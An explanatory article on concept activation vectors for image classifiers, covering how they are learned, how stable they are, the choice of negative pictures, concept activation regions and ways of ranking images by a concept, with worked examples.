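# Concept activation vectors: ranking images by a concept, and whether activation maps match the concept's direction

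## How can a concept be a direction inside an image classifier?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a list of numbers that represents a visual concept, such as "striped", inside a neural network that classifies images. The numbers define a direction in the space of the network's internal values, and photographs with stripes tend to lie further along it than photographs without them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; published in 2018) introduced the method.

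People use such a vector to sort photographs by how well they match it, to test whether shifting the network's values slightly along it raises the score for a class such as "zebra", and to mark where the concept appears in a picture. The last use works only if the network's values at a given place match the vector when the concept is there, and it is not obvious that they do.

Researchers still use CAVs. *ConEx* (2026) uses them to build heat maps for image classifiers, and *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) uses CAVs to check automatic graders of spoken English for bias related to age, gender or first language.

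### What pixel heat maps leave out

In 2017 saliency maps were a popular way to explain image classifications. A saliency map is a heat map that shades each pixel by how much it affects the score for a class. It can show that a zebra's flank mattered, but not whether that was because of the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the outline of the animal.

Kim and colleagues had two complaints about these maps. First, each map covers a single photograph, so anyone curious about zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it is unclear how important ears are to the class "cat". Second, the viewer can't choose which concept a map highlights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, adds that single pixels are a doubtful unit of explanation, because a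 pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and is lost under simple changes in brightness or contrast.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can read saliency maps correctly. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed on it, and varied how often the caption was correct. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions roughly showed whether it relied on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the image and the caption were to each network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This was one artificial task with two kinds of map, so it doesn't settle how useful heat maps are in general. But it does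 show that a map can look informative without helping people tell which of two things a network relied on.

Kim and colleagues wanted a way to ask in ordinary words how much "red" matters to "fire engine", or "female" to "apron". The obstacle, as they saw it, was that a network's state consists of pixel values and internal numbers, while people think in terms of stripes, colours and genders. Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) described Been Kim's project as a "translator for humans". In the 2017 method, the user defines a concept with example pictures, sometimes as few as 30. The network needs no retraining, and the concept need not be among the labels it learned. The method depends on a concept corresponding to something as simple as a direction. Following one picture through a network helps explain why anyone expected that.

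### One photograph, layer by layer

ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015. The copy used here learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A photograph of a zebra, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue).

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so most of its layers consist of small pattern detectors, called filters, that slide across the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers in a small window by the same weights, adds up the results and outputs one number. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and later layers combine these into parts and objects.

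A layer's activation is the set of numbers it produces for one image. These numbers form an activation map, a grid of positions over the image with one number per channel at each position. Each channel is one of the features that the layer computes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents the map as a cube, with two sides for the position in the image and the third for the channel. A slice at one channel shows where in the image that feature is strong, and the column of numbers at one position gives the strength of every feature there.

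The cube changes shape with depth. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, list the sizes for ResNet-50: 28 × 28 positions with 256 and then 512 channels, 14 × 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 × 7 with 2,048. The last of these maps represents the zebra image as 49 positions with 2,048 numbers at each.

How much of the photograph does one of the 49 positions depend on? The region of the input that can affect a value is the value's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute its width by working backwards from the last layer to the first. If the field is r positions wide after a layer, then before that layer it is s × r + (k − s) wide, where k is the width of the layer's window and s is the step by which the window moves. Two layers with three-pixel windows and a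 step of one give a field of three pixels, then five. Over a whole network the growth is large:

| Network | Receptive field at the last map (pixels) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 195 |
| VGG-16 | 212 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 |
| Inception v3 | 1,311 |

The centres of neighbouring receptive fields in ResNet-50's last map are 32 pixels apart, but each field is more than twice as wide as the photograph, so even the top-left position can depend on every pixel.

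A position in an activation map depends most on the pixels near the centre of its field, because they reach it by many more paths through the layers than pixels at the edge do. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, in simple stacks of layers, a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to that number. By their formula, 24 layers of three-pixel windows with equal weights have a field 49 pixels wide, but the bell curve has a standard deviation of only 4 pixels. Real networks are less uniform than these simple stacks, and Luo and colleagues found that the area of strong influence can widen during training. So each position in an activation map mainly reflects one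 place in the photograph, with some influence from elsewhere.

To compare whole photographs, a researcher has to turn each cube into a single list. Kim and colleagues did this by flattening, which keeps every number. Flattening ResNet-50's last map gives a list of 100,352 entries, each tied to one channel at one position. Pooling averages each channel over the grid, which reduces the same map to 2,048 entries. Alain and Bengio used pooling for ResNet-50 because early layers of some networks hold a few million numbers, so a classifier trained on them can fill gigabytes and may memorise its examples.

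Average pooling discards location. For example, a 2 × 2 grid with one channel might have the value 8 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere. Flattening it gives the list (8, 0, 0, 0), and averaging it gives 2. If the 8 moves to the bottom-right corner, the list becomes (0, 0, 0, 8), but the average is still 2.

### Measuring the match between two lists

A list of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point, so it has a direction. Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fine parallel lines and one for the colour green, and the zebra photograph scores (3, 4) after pooling. Let the direction for some concept be (4, 3).

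The dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results: 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The length of a list is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 5 for both of these. The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Here the angle is about 16 degrees.

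The cosine does not depend on how long the arrows are. A photograph with activations of (6, 8) has a dot product of 48 with the concept, twice the zebra's, but the same cosine of 0.96. A photograph with activations of (0, 20), all green and no lines, has a larger dot product of 60 but a cosine of only 0.6. The arithmetic is the same for 2,048 channels or 100,352 entries.

### One neuron or a mixture of many

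In the two-channel layer, the channel for lines is the direction (1, 0), while the direction (4, 3) mixes both channels. A single neuron or channel is therefore a special case, a direction along one axis. Researchers disagreed about which kind of direction is meaningful.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for random mixtures of units. Both sets of images had something visibly in common, for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, and pointed to similar findings for words, where directions between word vectors encode analogies. But they judged only the few top images, by eye, and conceded that this left the rest unexplained.

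Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), however, found in *Network Dissection* that the channels training produces align better with human concepts than random mixtures of those channels do. Using a data set with labels for 1,197 concepts, they checked whether each channel's strongest responses overlapped the labelled area of a concept. A channel counted as a detector if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area, which is a low threshold. They then randomly rotated the 256-channel space of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it classifies exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with their own detector fell by 80%.

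A CAV is learned from examples of the concept, unlike a random mixture of channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how well learned mixtures represent concepts. For each concept, they learned a weight for every channel in a layer and compared the weighted mixture with the best single channel. Across AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the mixture did at least as well at marking the concept's area for 76% to 92% of concepts, and at detecting its presence for 85% to 90%. Most of the exceptions had very few training examples or were tiny objects. For detection in the fifth layer, most categories of concept needed up to about 50 channels before accuracy levelled off. Roughly 15% of the channels in the first layer were each the best single channel for 20 or more concepts.

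These results are compatible, since single channels beat random directions and fitted directions usually beat single channels. Fong and Vedaldi also argue for mixtures of channels on the grounds that a layer has far fewer channels than a complex scene has concepts.

They also found meaning in the angles between directions. A direction's meaning evidently depends on the labels used to train it. Among vectors trained to mark the area a concept occupies, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (cosine 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). Among vectors trained only to detect whether a concept is present, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65), which appear in the same photographs as dogs.

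### Reading a concept with a linear probe

Researchers find such directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier they train on a layer's activations without changing the network. For a single concept, the probe computes w · a + b, where a is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It classifies the concept as present if the result is above zero. Because w has the same length as a, it is a direction in the same space.

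Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. They attached probes to ResNet-50 and had each one predict the ImageNet class from its layer. The error was 99% for a probe on the raw pixels, 76% at the end of the 28 × 28 stage, 51% at the end of the 14 × 14 stage, and 31% at the last map. The decline from layer to layer was almost perfectly steady.

No layer can add information about the photograph, so the improvement must come from rearranging the information already there. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The hexadecimal code for the image file contains the same information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to escape. A classifier's final layer is linear, so training rewards activations that a flat boundary can separate into classes. As a by-product, the classes also become easier to separate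 in earlier layers.

That is a good reason to expect directions for the classes the network was trained on. It is only suggestive for concepts such as stripes or gender, which may not be among the labels, so each concept needs checking at each layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers recognised colours well throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, note that even a successful linear classifier may be picking up a correlation that the network never uses. Labroo and colleagues add that the assumption of one direction per concept is weaker for large models, which tend to store many factors in overlapping directions.

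Kim and colleagues turned the probe into a CAV by training it to separate pictures of a concept from other pictures and keeping the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The labels apply to whole pictures and don't mark where a concept such as stripes appears. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, observes that locating a concept from such labels is hard. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this problem by training on outlined areas, position by position. A vector learned from whole pictures is trained without that location information, and when someone compares it with each of the 49 positions in ResNet-50's last map, each position's receptive field covers the entire photograph.

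## How is a concept activation vector learned?

To learn a CAV for "striped", Kim and colleagues start with two sets of pictures. The concept set shows striped things, and the negative set usually consists of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. They run each picture through the network, record its activation at one chosen layer, and flatten that activation into a list of numbers, a. They then train a linear classifier, or probe, to distinguish the lists of one set from those of the other.

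The probe's boundary is the set of activations a whose score, v · a + b, is zero. It is a line if a has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. Any two points a and a′ on the boundary both score zero, so v · (a − a′) = 0. The weight vector v, which is the CAV, is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, and it points towards the concept's side. Only its direction matters, so researchers usually scale it to a length of 1.

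There are several ways to find v. The code that accompanies the 2017 method uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest gap between itself and the nearest pictures. The main alternative is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · a + b)), and chooses v and b to minimise this loss:

L(v, b) = − (mean of log p(a) over the concept set) − (mean of log(1 − p(a)) over the negative set)

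The loss is small when the concept pictures have probabilities near 1 and the others have probabilities near 0.

The sets are small, sometimes only 30 pictures. Martin (2019) tested the method closely in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, using 50 pictures per set and holding back a third of them to check the classifier. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, recommend at least 60 because accuracy stayed high in their tests at that size and above.

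Every layer needs its own CAV, and a concept is easier to detect at some layers than at others. Martin trained classifiers at layers throughout Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015. Classifiers for textures reached very high accuracy by the middle layers, while those for scenes such as roads improved gradually with depth. Classifiers for colours rarely exceeded 90% accuracy at any layer, possibly because random photographs often contain the colour too.

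### One concept against another

Kim and colleagues also train CAVs with pictures of a second concept in place of the random photographs, and they call these relative CAVs. Their example is brown hair and black hair, whose CAVs are far from perpendicular when the analyst learns each one separately. A classifier trained to separate brown hair from black hair gives a vector for the difference between them. With three textures, the negative set for stripes can be all the pictures of dots and meshes.

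In a toy layer with three channels, for hair, brown and black, a typical picture of brown hair might have the activation (1, 1, 0), one of black hair (1, 0, 1), and a random picture (0, 0, 0). Subtracting the random picture from each gives the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the hair channel. Subtracting black hair from brown hair instead gives a relative CAV with the direction (0, 1, −1), which has no hair component. This direction separates the two hair colours, but a brown table with the activation (0, 1, 0) has the same dot product with it as brown hair does. A relative CAV is therefore informative only about pictures that show one of the two concepts.

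### A hundred pictures and 131,072 numbers

With this little data, a linear classifier can separate the two sets even if the network doesn't represent the concept as a direction.

Martin lists mixed9, one of the last layers in Inception v3, as having 8 × 8 positions with 2,048 channels each, or 131,072 numbers per picture. Suppose each set has 50 pictures and we require a score of exactly +1 for every concept picture and −1 for every other picture. That gives 100 equations with 131,073 unknowns, counting b. Unless some of the equations are redundant, they have a solution for any labels, even random ones. The vector and b can then vary in 130,973 independent directions without changing any training score.

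In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a logistic regression on a late layer of ResNet-50 for each of 148 kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and buildings, with 50 pictures in each set. Every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly, but average accuracy on new pictures was 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on held-out pictures is therefore more informative than training accuracy, though it too can be high because the classifier has learned something that merely accompanies the concept.

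Kim and colleagues point out that even two sets of random pictures yield a CAV. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose TCAV scores are inconsistent.

If many boundaries fit the data, the one that logistic regression learns depends partly on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step. Suppose there is one concept picture with an activation of 1 and one negative picture with an activation of −1, and b is zero. Each picture contributes log(1 + e^−v) to the loss, which is 0.31 for v = 1 and 0.00005 for v = 10. The loss keeps falling as v grows, so it has no minimum, and v grows until the optimiser stops. In this one-dimensional example, the optimiser affects only the length of the vector, but in 131,072 dimensions it can also affect the direction. According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues,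 plain gradient descent drifts towards the direction with the widest gap, as an SVM does, while Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, gives a significantly different vector. Adding a penalty on the length of v, known as regularisation, gives the loss a single minimum, but the vector then depends on the strength of the penalty.

An SVM's vector can also depend on the random seed, because the standard code trains the SVM by an approximate method that visits the pictures in random order and stops after a set number of rounds. Martin found that training the same classifier on the same pictures with a different seed could give a surprisingly different vector.

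An SVM also depends heavily on a few pictures, because only those nearest the boundary affect it. Martin's "striped" set consisted mostly of close-up textures that filled the frame, and the SVM trained on it detected stripes in only 44 of 150 photographs of zebras. After Martin added one zebra photograph to the set, the SVM detected stripes in 136. One picture can therefore redefine the concept, though an analyst might welcome the change in this case.

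### Comparing averages instead

Martin's remedy was to skip the classifier and subtract the average activation of the negative set from the average activation of the concept set:

v = (mean of a over the concept set) − (mean of a over the negative set)

Computing the vector involves no optimisation or random seed. Every picture counts equally, so no single one can change the result much. When Martin removed the training pictures one at a time, most of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the original.

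FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, gives the same direction as the difference of means. It subtracts the average of all the pictures, concept and negative together, from the average of the concept set. When the two sets are the same size, the overall average lies halfway between their averages, so the result is half the difference of means. Unequal sizes change this factor but not the direction.

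Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the difference of means for another reason. They argue that a classifier finds the direction that best separates the examples, which may not be the concept's direction. The argument comes from brain imaging, where researchers had long misread the weights of linear classifiers.

Suppose a layer has two channels. Channel 1 responds to both the concept and noise, which is anything unrelated to the concept, including other things in the picture. Channel 2 responds only to the same noise. If c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is the noise, the activation is (c + n, n).

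A classifier learns the direction (1, −1), because subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 cancels the noise and leaves exactly c. The difference of means is (1, 0), provided that the noise has the same average in both sets. The two vectors treat these images differently:

| Image | Activation | Dot product with (1, −1) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, no noise | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
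| No concept, noise of 3 | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The classifier's vector ranks the images correctly, but the difference of means ranks them in the wrong order. Using the cosine instead happens to fix the order for this pair, since the cosines with (1, 0) are 1 and 0.71, but it doesn't help in general. For example, an image with the concept and noise of −3 has the activation (−2, −3), whose cosine with (1, 0) is −0.55.

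Adding the concept to an image without changing anything else moves the activation from (n, n) to (n + 1, n), a change of (1, 0). The difference of means correctly describes this effect on the layer, while the classifier's vector is 45 degrees off. The −1 in the classifier's vector cancels noise and doesn't mean that the concept suppresses channel 2.

The two methods are closer relatives than the example suggests. A classical method, Fisher's discriminant, has the direction

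v ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ_c − μ_r)

where μ_c and μ_r are the average activations of the concept and negative sets, and the matrix Σ records how the activations vary together within each set. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is the step that cancels shared noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the channels vary independently, that step only rescales the vector and the result is the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues use this to argue that SVMs should often give a similar direction too, since an SVM is equivalent to Fisher's method applied to the pictures nearest the boundary, and in very high dimensions most pictures count as near.

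Ridge regression is a linear classifier with a penalty on the squared length of its weights. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the vector it learns approaches half the difference of means as the penalty grows. In the two-channel example, ridge regression gives the direction (1, −s² / (s² + λ)), where s² is the variance of the noise and λ is the strength of the penalty. This direction is (1, −1) with no penalty, (1, −0.5) when λ equals s², and nearly (1, 0) when λ is very large.

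### Which vector is better?

Pahde and colleagues tested the methods on pictures in which they could control the concept. They stamped times onto some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They compared each picture with a matching version without the concept, and took the difference between the two activations as the concept's true direction. The difference of means had a higher cosine with the true direction than an SVM did, for all three data sets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

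The experiment defines the true direction by what adding a concept changes, so this is good evidence about that change. It doesn't show that the difference of means is the better detector, and Pahde and colleagues think a classifier might be preferable for deciding whether a concept is present.

A classifier may lose its advantage when there are few pictures. For mixed9, the matrix Σ has more than 17 billion entries, and 100 pictures are far too few to estimate it, so a classifier can cancel only some of the noise. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained both kinds of vector on 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones. The difference of means was slightly more accurate than the SVM for most networks, for example 95% against 93% on Inception v3, but the SVM was more accurate on ConvNeXt-XXL, a much larger network, by 93% to 90%. The difference of means also outperformed the full version of Fisher's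 discriminant on various networks.

Their clearer results are about speed and stability. To measure stability, they repeated the training with 30 different sets of random pictures and calculated the average cosine between the resulting vectors. The times are for a single CAV, and all figures are averages over concepts and layers.

| Network | Numbers per layer | Time, difference of means | Time, SVM | Cosine between repeats, difference of means | Cosine between repeats, SVM |
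|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 206,169 | 0.4 s | 44.7 s | 0.795 | 0.338 |
| ResNet-50 | 341,197 | 1.1 s | 135.4 s | 0.816 | 0.400 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 753,830 | 5.5 s | 269.6 s | 0.831 | 0.449 |
| RegNetY | 1,869,479 | 8.2 s | unfinished after four days | 0.734 | none |

Schmalwasser and colleagues report a 46-fold speed-up on average and a 64-fold speed-up at most, but the average times for the first two networks imply a speed-up of more than 100-fold.

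A cosine of 0.338 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, so two SVM vectors for the same concept, in the same layer of the same network, are closer to perpendicular than to pointing the same way. The difference of means does much better, but the angle is still about 37 degrees, even in an easy test where the concept pictures stayed the same in every repeat. The two methods agreed fairly well, with average cosines between 0.81 and 0.90.

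### How much the vector depends on the sample

Those repeats suggest treating a CAV as a random quantity, one draw from the many vectors that other pictures would have given. Schnoor and colleagues work out the mean and spread of these draws. For the difference of means, with n_c concept pictures and n_r negative ones, they are

mean of v = μ_c − μ_r

covariance of v = Σ_c / n_c + Σ_r / n_r

where μ_c and μ_r now stand for the true averages over all possible pictures of each kind, and Σ_c and Σ_r describe how much the activations vary within each kind.

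Suppose the noise in the two-channel example has a standard deviation of 3. The average noise in 50 concept pictures will typically differ from the average in 50 negative pictures by about 0.6. If the difference is d, the vector comes out as (1 + d, d) instead of (1, 0), so a typical result might be (1.6, 0.6) or (0.4, −0.6). With 5,000 pictures in each set, the typical size of d falls to about 0.06.

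Because random pictures take almost no effort to collect and concept pictures take more, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, keep the concept set fixed and study how the variability of v changes as the number of random pictures, N, grows. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of all the entries of v, and prove that it falls in proportion to 1/N. This holds for logistic regression, SVMs and the difference of means. With ten times as many random pictures, the variance is a tenth as large and the typical deviation is roughly a third as large.

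In their experiments the rule fitted well. For ResNet-50 they varied N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each size for concepts such as "striped" and "dotted", and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The rule also fitted other image classifiers and networks for text and for tables of census data. On the census data, the difference of means had the lowest variability for a given amount of computing. They recommend using the difference of means with as many random pictures as computing resources allow.

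That advice departs from the original code, which trims the negative set to match the size of the concept set, as Martin notes. A classifier needs balanced sets, or weights that correct for the imbalance, because otherwise it can score well by always predicting the larger set. The difference of means doesn't have this problem. Martin found that the averages of 500-picture negative sets were consistently closer to the overall average than those of 50-picture sets.

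However, extra random pictures reduce only one of the two terms in the covariance. Suppose the pictures in both sets vary equally, with a total variance of T. Fifty pictures in each set give v a variance of 0.04 T. Using 500 random pictures instead of 50 lowers this to 0.022 T, and even an unlimited number would only halve it, to 0.02 T. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that v is stable around a particular vector, but that vector still depends on which concept pictures the analyst collected.

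Removing training pictures changes the vector more when the concept pictures are less alike. Martin deleted 30 of 34 training pictures at random, learned a new vector from the remaining four, and compared it with the original. Over 50 trials, the lowest cosine between the two vectors was about 0.75 for "striped" and about 0.6 for "grassland". In the layer used to learn the vectors, the grassland pictures were on average a third further from their own mean than the striped ones, and almost as far apart as random photographs.

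*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that a more stable CAV does not always give a more stable TCAV score, because the score counts only the sign of each image's response. When a response is near zero, a slight change can flip its sign.

### What belongs in the negative set?

A CAV depends on the kind of negative pictures used, however many there are. The mean of v contains μ_r, so replacing random photographs with pictures of other textures changes the vector, and a larger sample only estimates the new vector more precisely. Schnoor and colleagues call this choice "rather arbitrary" and say earlier work largely overlooked it. They support the point with an attack that manipulates a CAV to raise or lower TCAV scores. The attack is a worst case, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary choices of negative pictures matter.

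Some of the random photographs will contain the concept by accident, but this is a minor problem, at least for the difference of means. If a share q of them do, and those pictures resemble the concept set, then μ_r is the mean of a mixture of the two kinds. The expected vector then points in the same direction as it would with a clean negative set, but is (1 − q) times as long.

The same reasoning applies to random pictures that end up in the concept set. Martin added 50 random pictures to a set of 34 striped ones and found that the vector's direction remained fairly similar, though its length should fall to about 40% of the original. Systematic impurities are more harmful because adding more pictures doesn't remove them. If every striped picture is also a close-up and the random photographs are not, the vector will represent "close-up" as well as "striped".

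### Concepts that no single direction captures

All of these methods assume that the concept has a direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that a network can separate its classes perfectly without having a direction for a given concept.

Their example is a hypothetical classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows whose last hidden layer has two channels, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The network can tell the four animals apart perfectly, since each has its own corner, but no linear classifier can separate the striped animals from the other two. It would need v · a + b to be positive for tigers and zebras and negative for lions and cows. The activations within each pair cancel, so adding the pair's two scores gives 2b, and b would have to be both positive and negative. The best possible linear classifier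 gets three of the four animals right. The difference of means gives no direction at all, because both averages are (0, 0).

This is compatible with the 148 perfectly separable concepts. When a layer has far more numbers than there are pictures, small accidental differences between pictures are enough to separate the training set, even if the animals are arranged like this. The failure would show up as poor accuracy on new pictures.

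Crabbé and van der Schaar propose to represent such a concept by a region of the activation space, which can consist of several separate clusters. They begin with a kernel, κ(a, a′), a function that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the concept pictures minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

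ρ(a) = (mean of κ(a, a′) over the concept set) − (mean of κ(a, a′) over the negative set)

The concept activation region is roughly where this density is positive. With κ(a, a′) = e^−‖a − a′‖², a new picture at (0.8, 1), near the tigers, has a closeness of 0.96 to tigers and almost 0 to zebras, an average of 0.48. Its closeness to lions and cows is 0.02 and 0.04, an average of 0.03. The density is the difference, 0.45, so the picture lies in the region for stripes, as would a picture near the zebras. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit an SVM with this kernel. The SVM draws a curved boundary and doesn't have to compare each new picture with every example. They report that these regions describe how concepts are scattered in real networks substantially more accurately than linear classifiers do.

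The regions take more computation than a CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time grows with the square of the number of random pictures for a region, and linearly for a CAV. A region also has no single direction, so there is no vector to take a cosine with or lay over an activation map.

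## How are images ranked by a concept, and what does the ranking measure?

To rank images by a concept, Kim and colleagues run photographs that they did not use to train the CAV through the network, up to the layer where they learned the vector. They compute the cosine between each photograph's activation and the CAV, sort the photographs from highest cosine to lowest, and look at both ends of the list. The new activations need to be flattened or pooled in the same way as the activations used to train the CAV.

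Including the training photographs in the ranking would do little to test whether the vector generalizes to other images, because the concept photographs among them would probably rank near the top even if it didn't.

The cosines themselves are hard to interpret, so the order of the images is easier to use. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with an activation, where d is the number of entries in the activation. Inception v3's mixed9 layer has 131,072 entries, which gives a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.1 can therefore be a close match, and the same cosine can mean different things at different layers.

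### Pinstripes and neckties

Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by a CAV for "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes, which the researchers thought might relate to the suits or ties CEOs wear. They also sorted photographs of neckties by a CAV for "model women", and the top three showed women in neckties. Their other lists include corgis and salmon sorted by "porous", and doctors and bosses sorted by "lab coat".

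They concluded that sorting images helps to confirm, by eye, that a CAV reflects the intended concept, and that it can reveal biases in the example pictures that define the concept. The pinstripes are consistent with both conclusions. If "CEO" is supposed to include business dress, they confirm that the vector works. If it is supposed to mean a person's role, they suggest that many of the example pictures showed suits and that the vector partly represents suits. The ranking can't determine which interpretation is right, because that depends on what the analyst meant by "CEO".

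When the negative set consists of random photographs, a low-ranked image has little in common with the concept pictures, but it doesn't necessarily show the opposite of the concept. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, found this problem in an image search tool for pathologists. Users who asked for less of the concept "fused glands" expected to see separate glands, but sometimes got tissue with no glands. Cai and colleagues responded by training relative CAVs, which use pictures of the opposing concept as the negative set.

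### Four ways to score an image

The dot product is another way to compare an activation with a CAV, and it can rank images differently from the cosine. Suppose a layer has two channels and the CAV is (1, 0), so only channel 1 counts towards the concept. Image A has the activation (3, 4) and image B has (2, 0.5). The dot product ranks A first, by 3 to 2. The cosine divides these dot products by the lengths of the activations, 5 and 2.06, and ranks B first, by 0.97 to 0.60.

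Image A has more of the concept than B, but it has even more of something else. The dot product measures how much of the concept an activation contains, while the cosine measures how much of the whole activation the concept accounts for. The square of the cosine is the concept's share of the activation's squared length, which is 36% for A and 94% for B. Ranking by cosine could therefore place a plain striped cloth above a crowded street scene with a more strongly striped awning.

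A third option is the output of the linear classifier, v · a + b. This gives the same ranking as the dot product, because adding the same b to every image's score doesn't change their order. The offset b does affect which images count as having the concept, which are those that score above zero. If b is −2.5, image A scores 0.5 and counts, while image B scores −0.5 and doesn't, even though the cosine ranks B first. The difference of means has no offset, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add one by placing the cut-off halfway between the scores of the two sets' averages, which gave the highest accuracy in their tests.

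Martin mentions a fourth option, the straight-line distance from an image's activation to the average activation of the concept set. The table uses an assumed average of (3, 1).

| Score | Image A | Image B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3 | 2 | A |
| Classifier output, with b = −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A |
| Cosine | 0.60 | 0.97 | B |
| Distance to the concept mean | 3 | 1.12 | B |

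This distance penalises images for having more of the concept than usual. An image at (6, 1) is 3 away from the average, the same distance as A, although its dot product with the CAV is twice as large. The distance also does not use the negative set, so an image can rank high for features that the concept pictures share with photographs in general.

Both problems disappear if the score is instead how much closer an image is to the concept mean, μ_c, than to the negative mean, μ_r. With squared distances, the length of a cancels out:

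‖a − μ_r‖² − ‖a − μ_c‖² = 2 a · (μ_c − μ_r) + constant

The right-hand side contains the dot product with the difference of means, so ranking images by that dot product is the same as ranking them by which of the two means they are closer to.

All these scores treat an image as a single list of numbers. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) instead takes the dot product of the CAV with the activation at each position of the grid, and ranks the image by the highest value. An image can therefore rank high because of a good match at one position, whatever else it contains.

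### What the cosine discards

The cosine ignores the strength of the activation. This helps if strength varies for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as a photograph's contrast. But strength can also be evidence that the concept is present. An image with the activation (0.02, 0.005) has the same cosine as image B, even though it barely activates the concept's channel.

The cosine also leaves out the classifier's offset, so it has no natural cut-off. The classifier's boundary generally doesn't pass through the origin, so the sign of the cosine doesn't reliably show whether the concept is present.

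A related problem arises because convolutional networks commonly apply ReLU, a function that replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting activations all lie in the region of the space where no coordinate is negative, and much of each one may be a component that photographs have in common.

Suppose the average activation over a large collection is (5, 5) and the CAV is again (1, 0). Image C, at (6, 5), has more of the concept than average and is otherwise typical. Image D, at (5, 2), has an average amount of the concept and unusually low activation in channel 2. D's cosine with the CAV is 0.93 and C's is 0.77, so D ranks first. Centring subtracts the average activation from each image's activation before taking the cosine. This gives (1, 0) for C and (0, −3) for D. Their cosines are then 1 and 0, so C ranks first.

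To see why this happens, write an activation as a = m + d, where m is the average and d is the image's deviation from it. Then

cos(a, v) = (m · v + d · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

The term m · v is the same for every image, but the cosine divides it by ‖a‖, which differs between images. Images with weak activations therefore move up the list when m · v is large and positive, and down when it is large and negative. The term doesn't affect a ranking by dot product, because it adds the same amount to every score.

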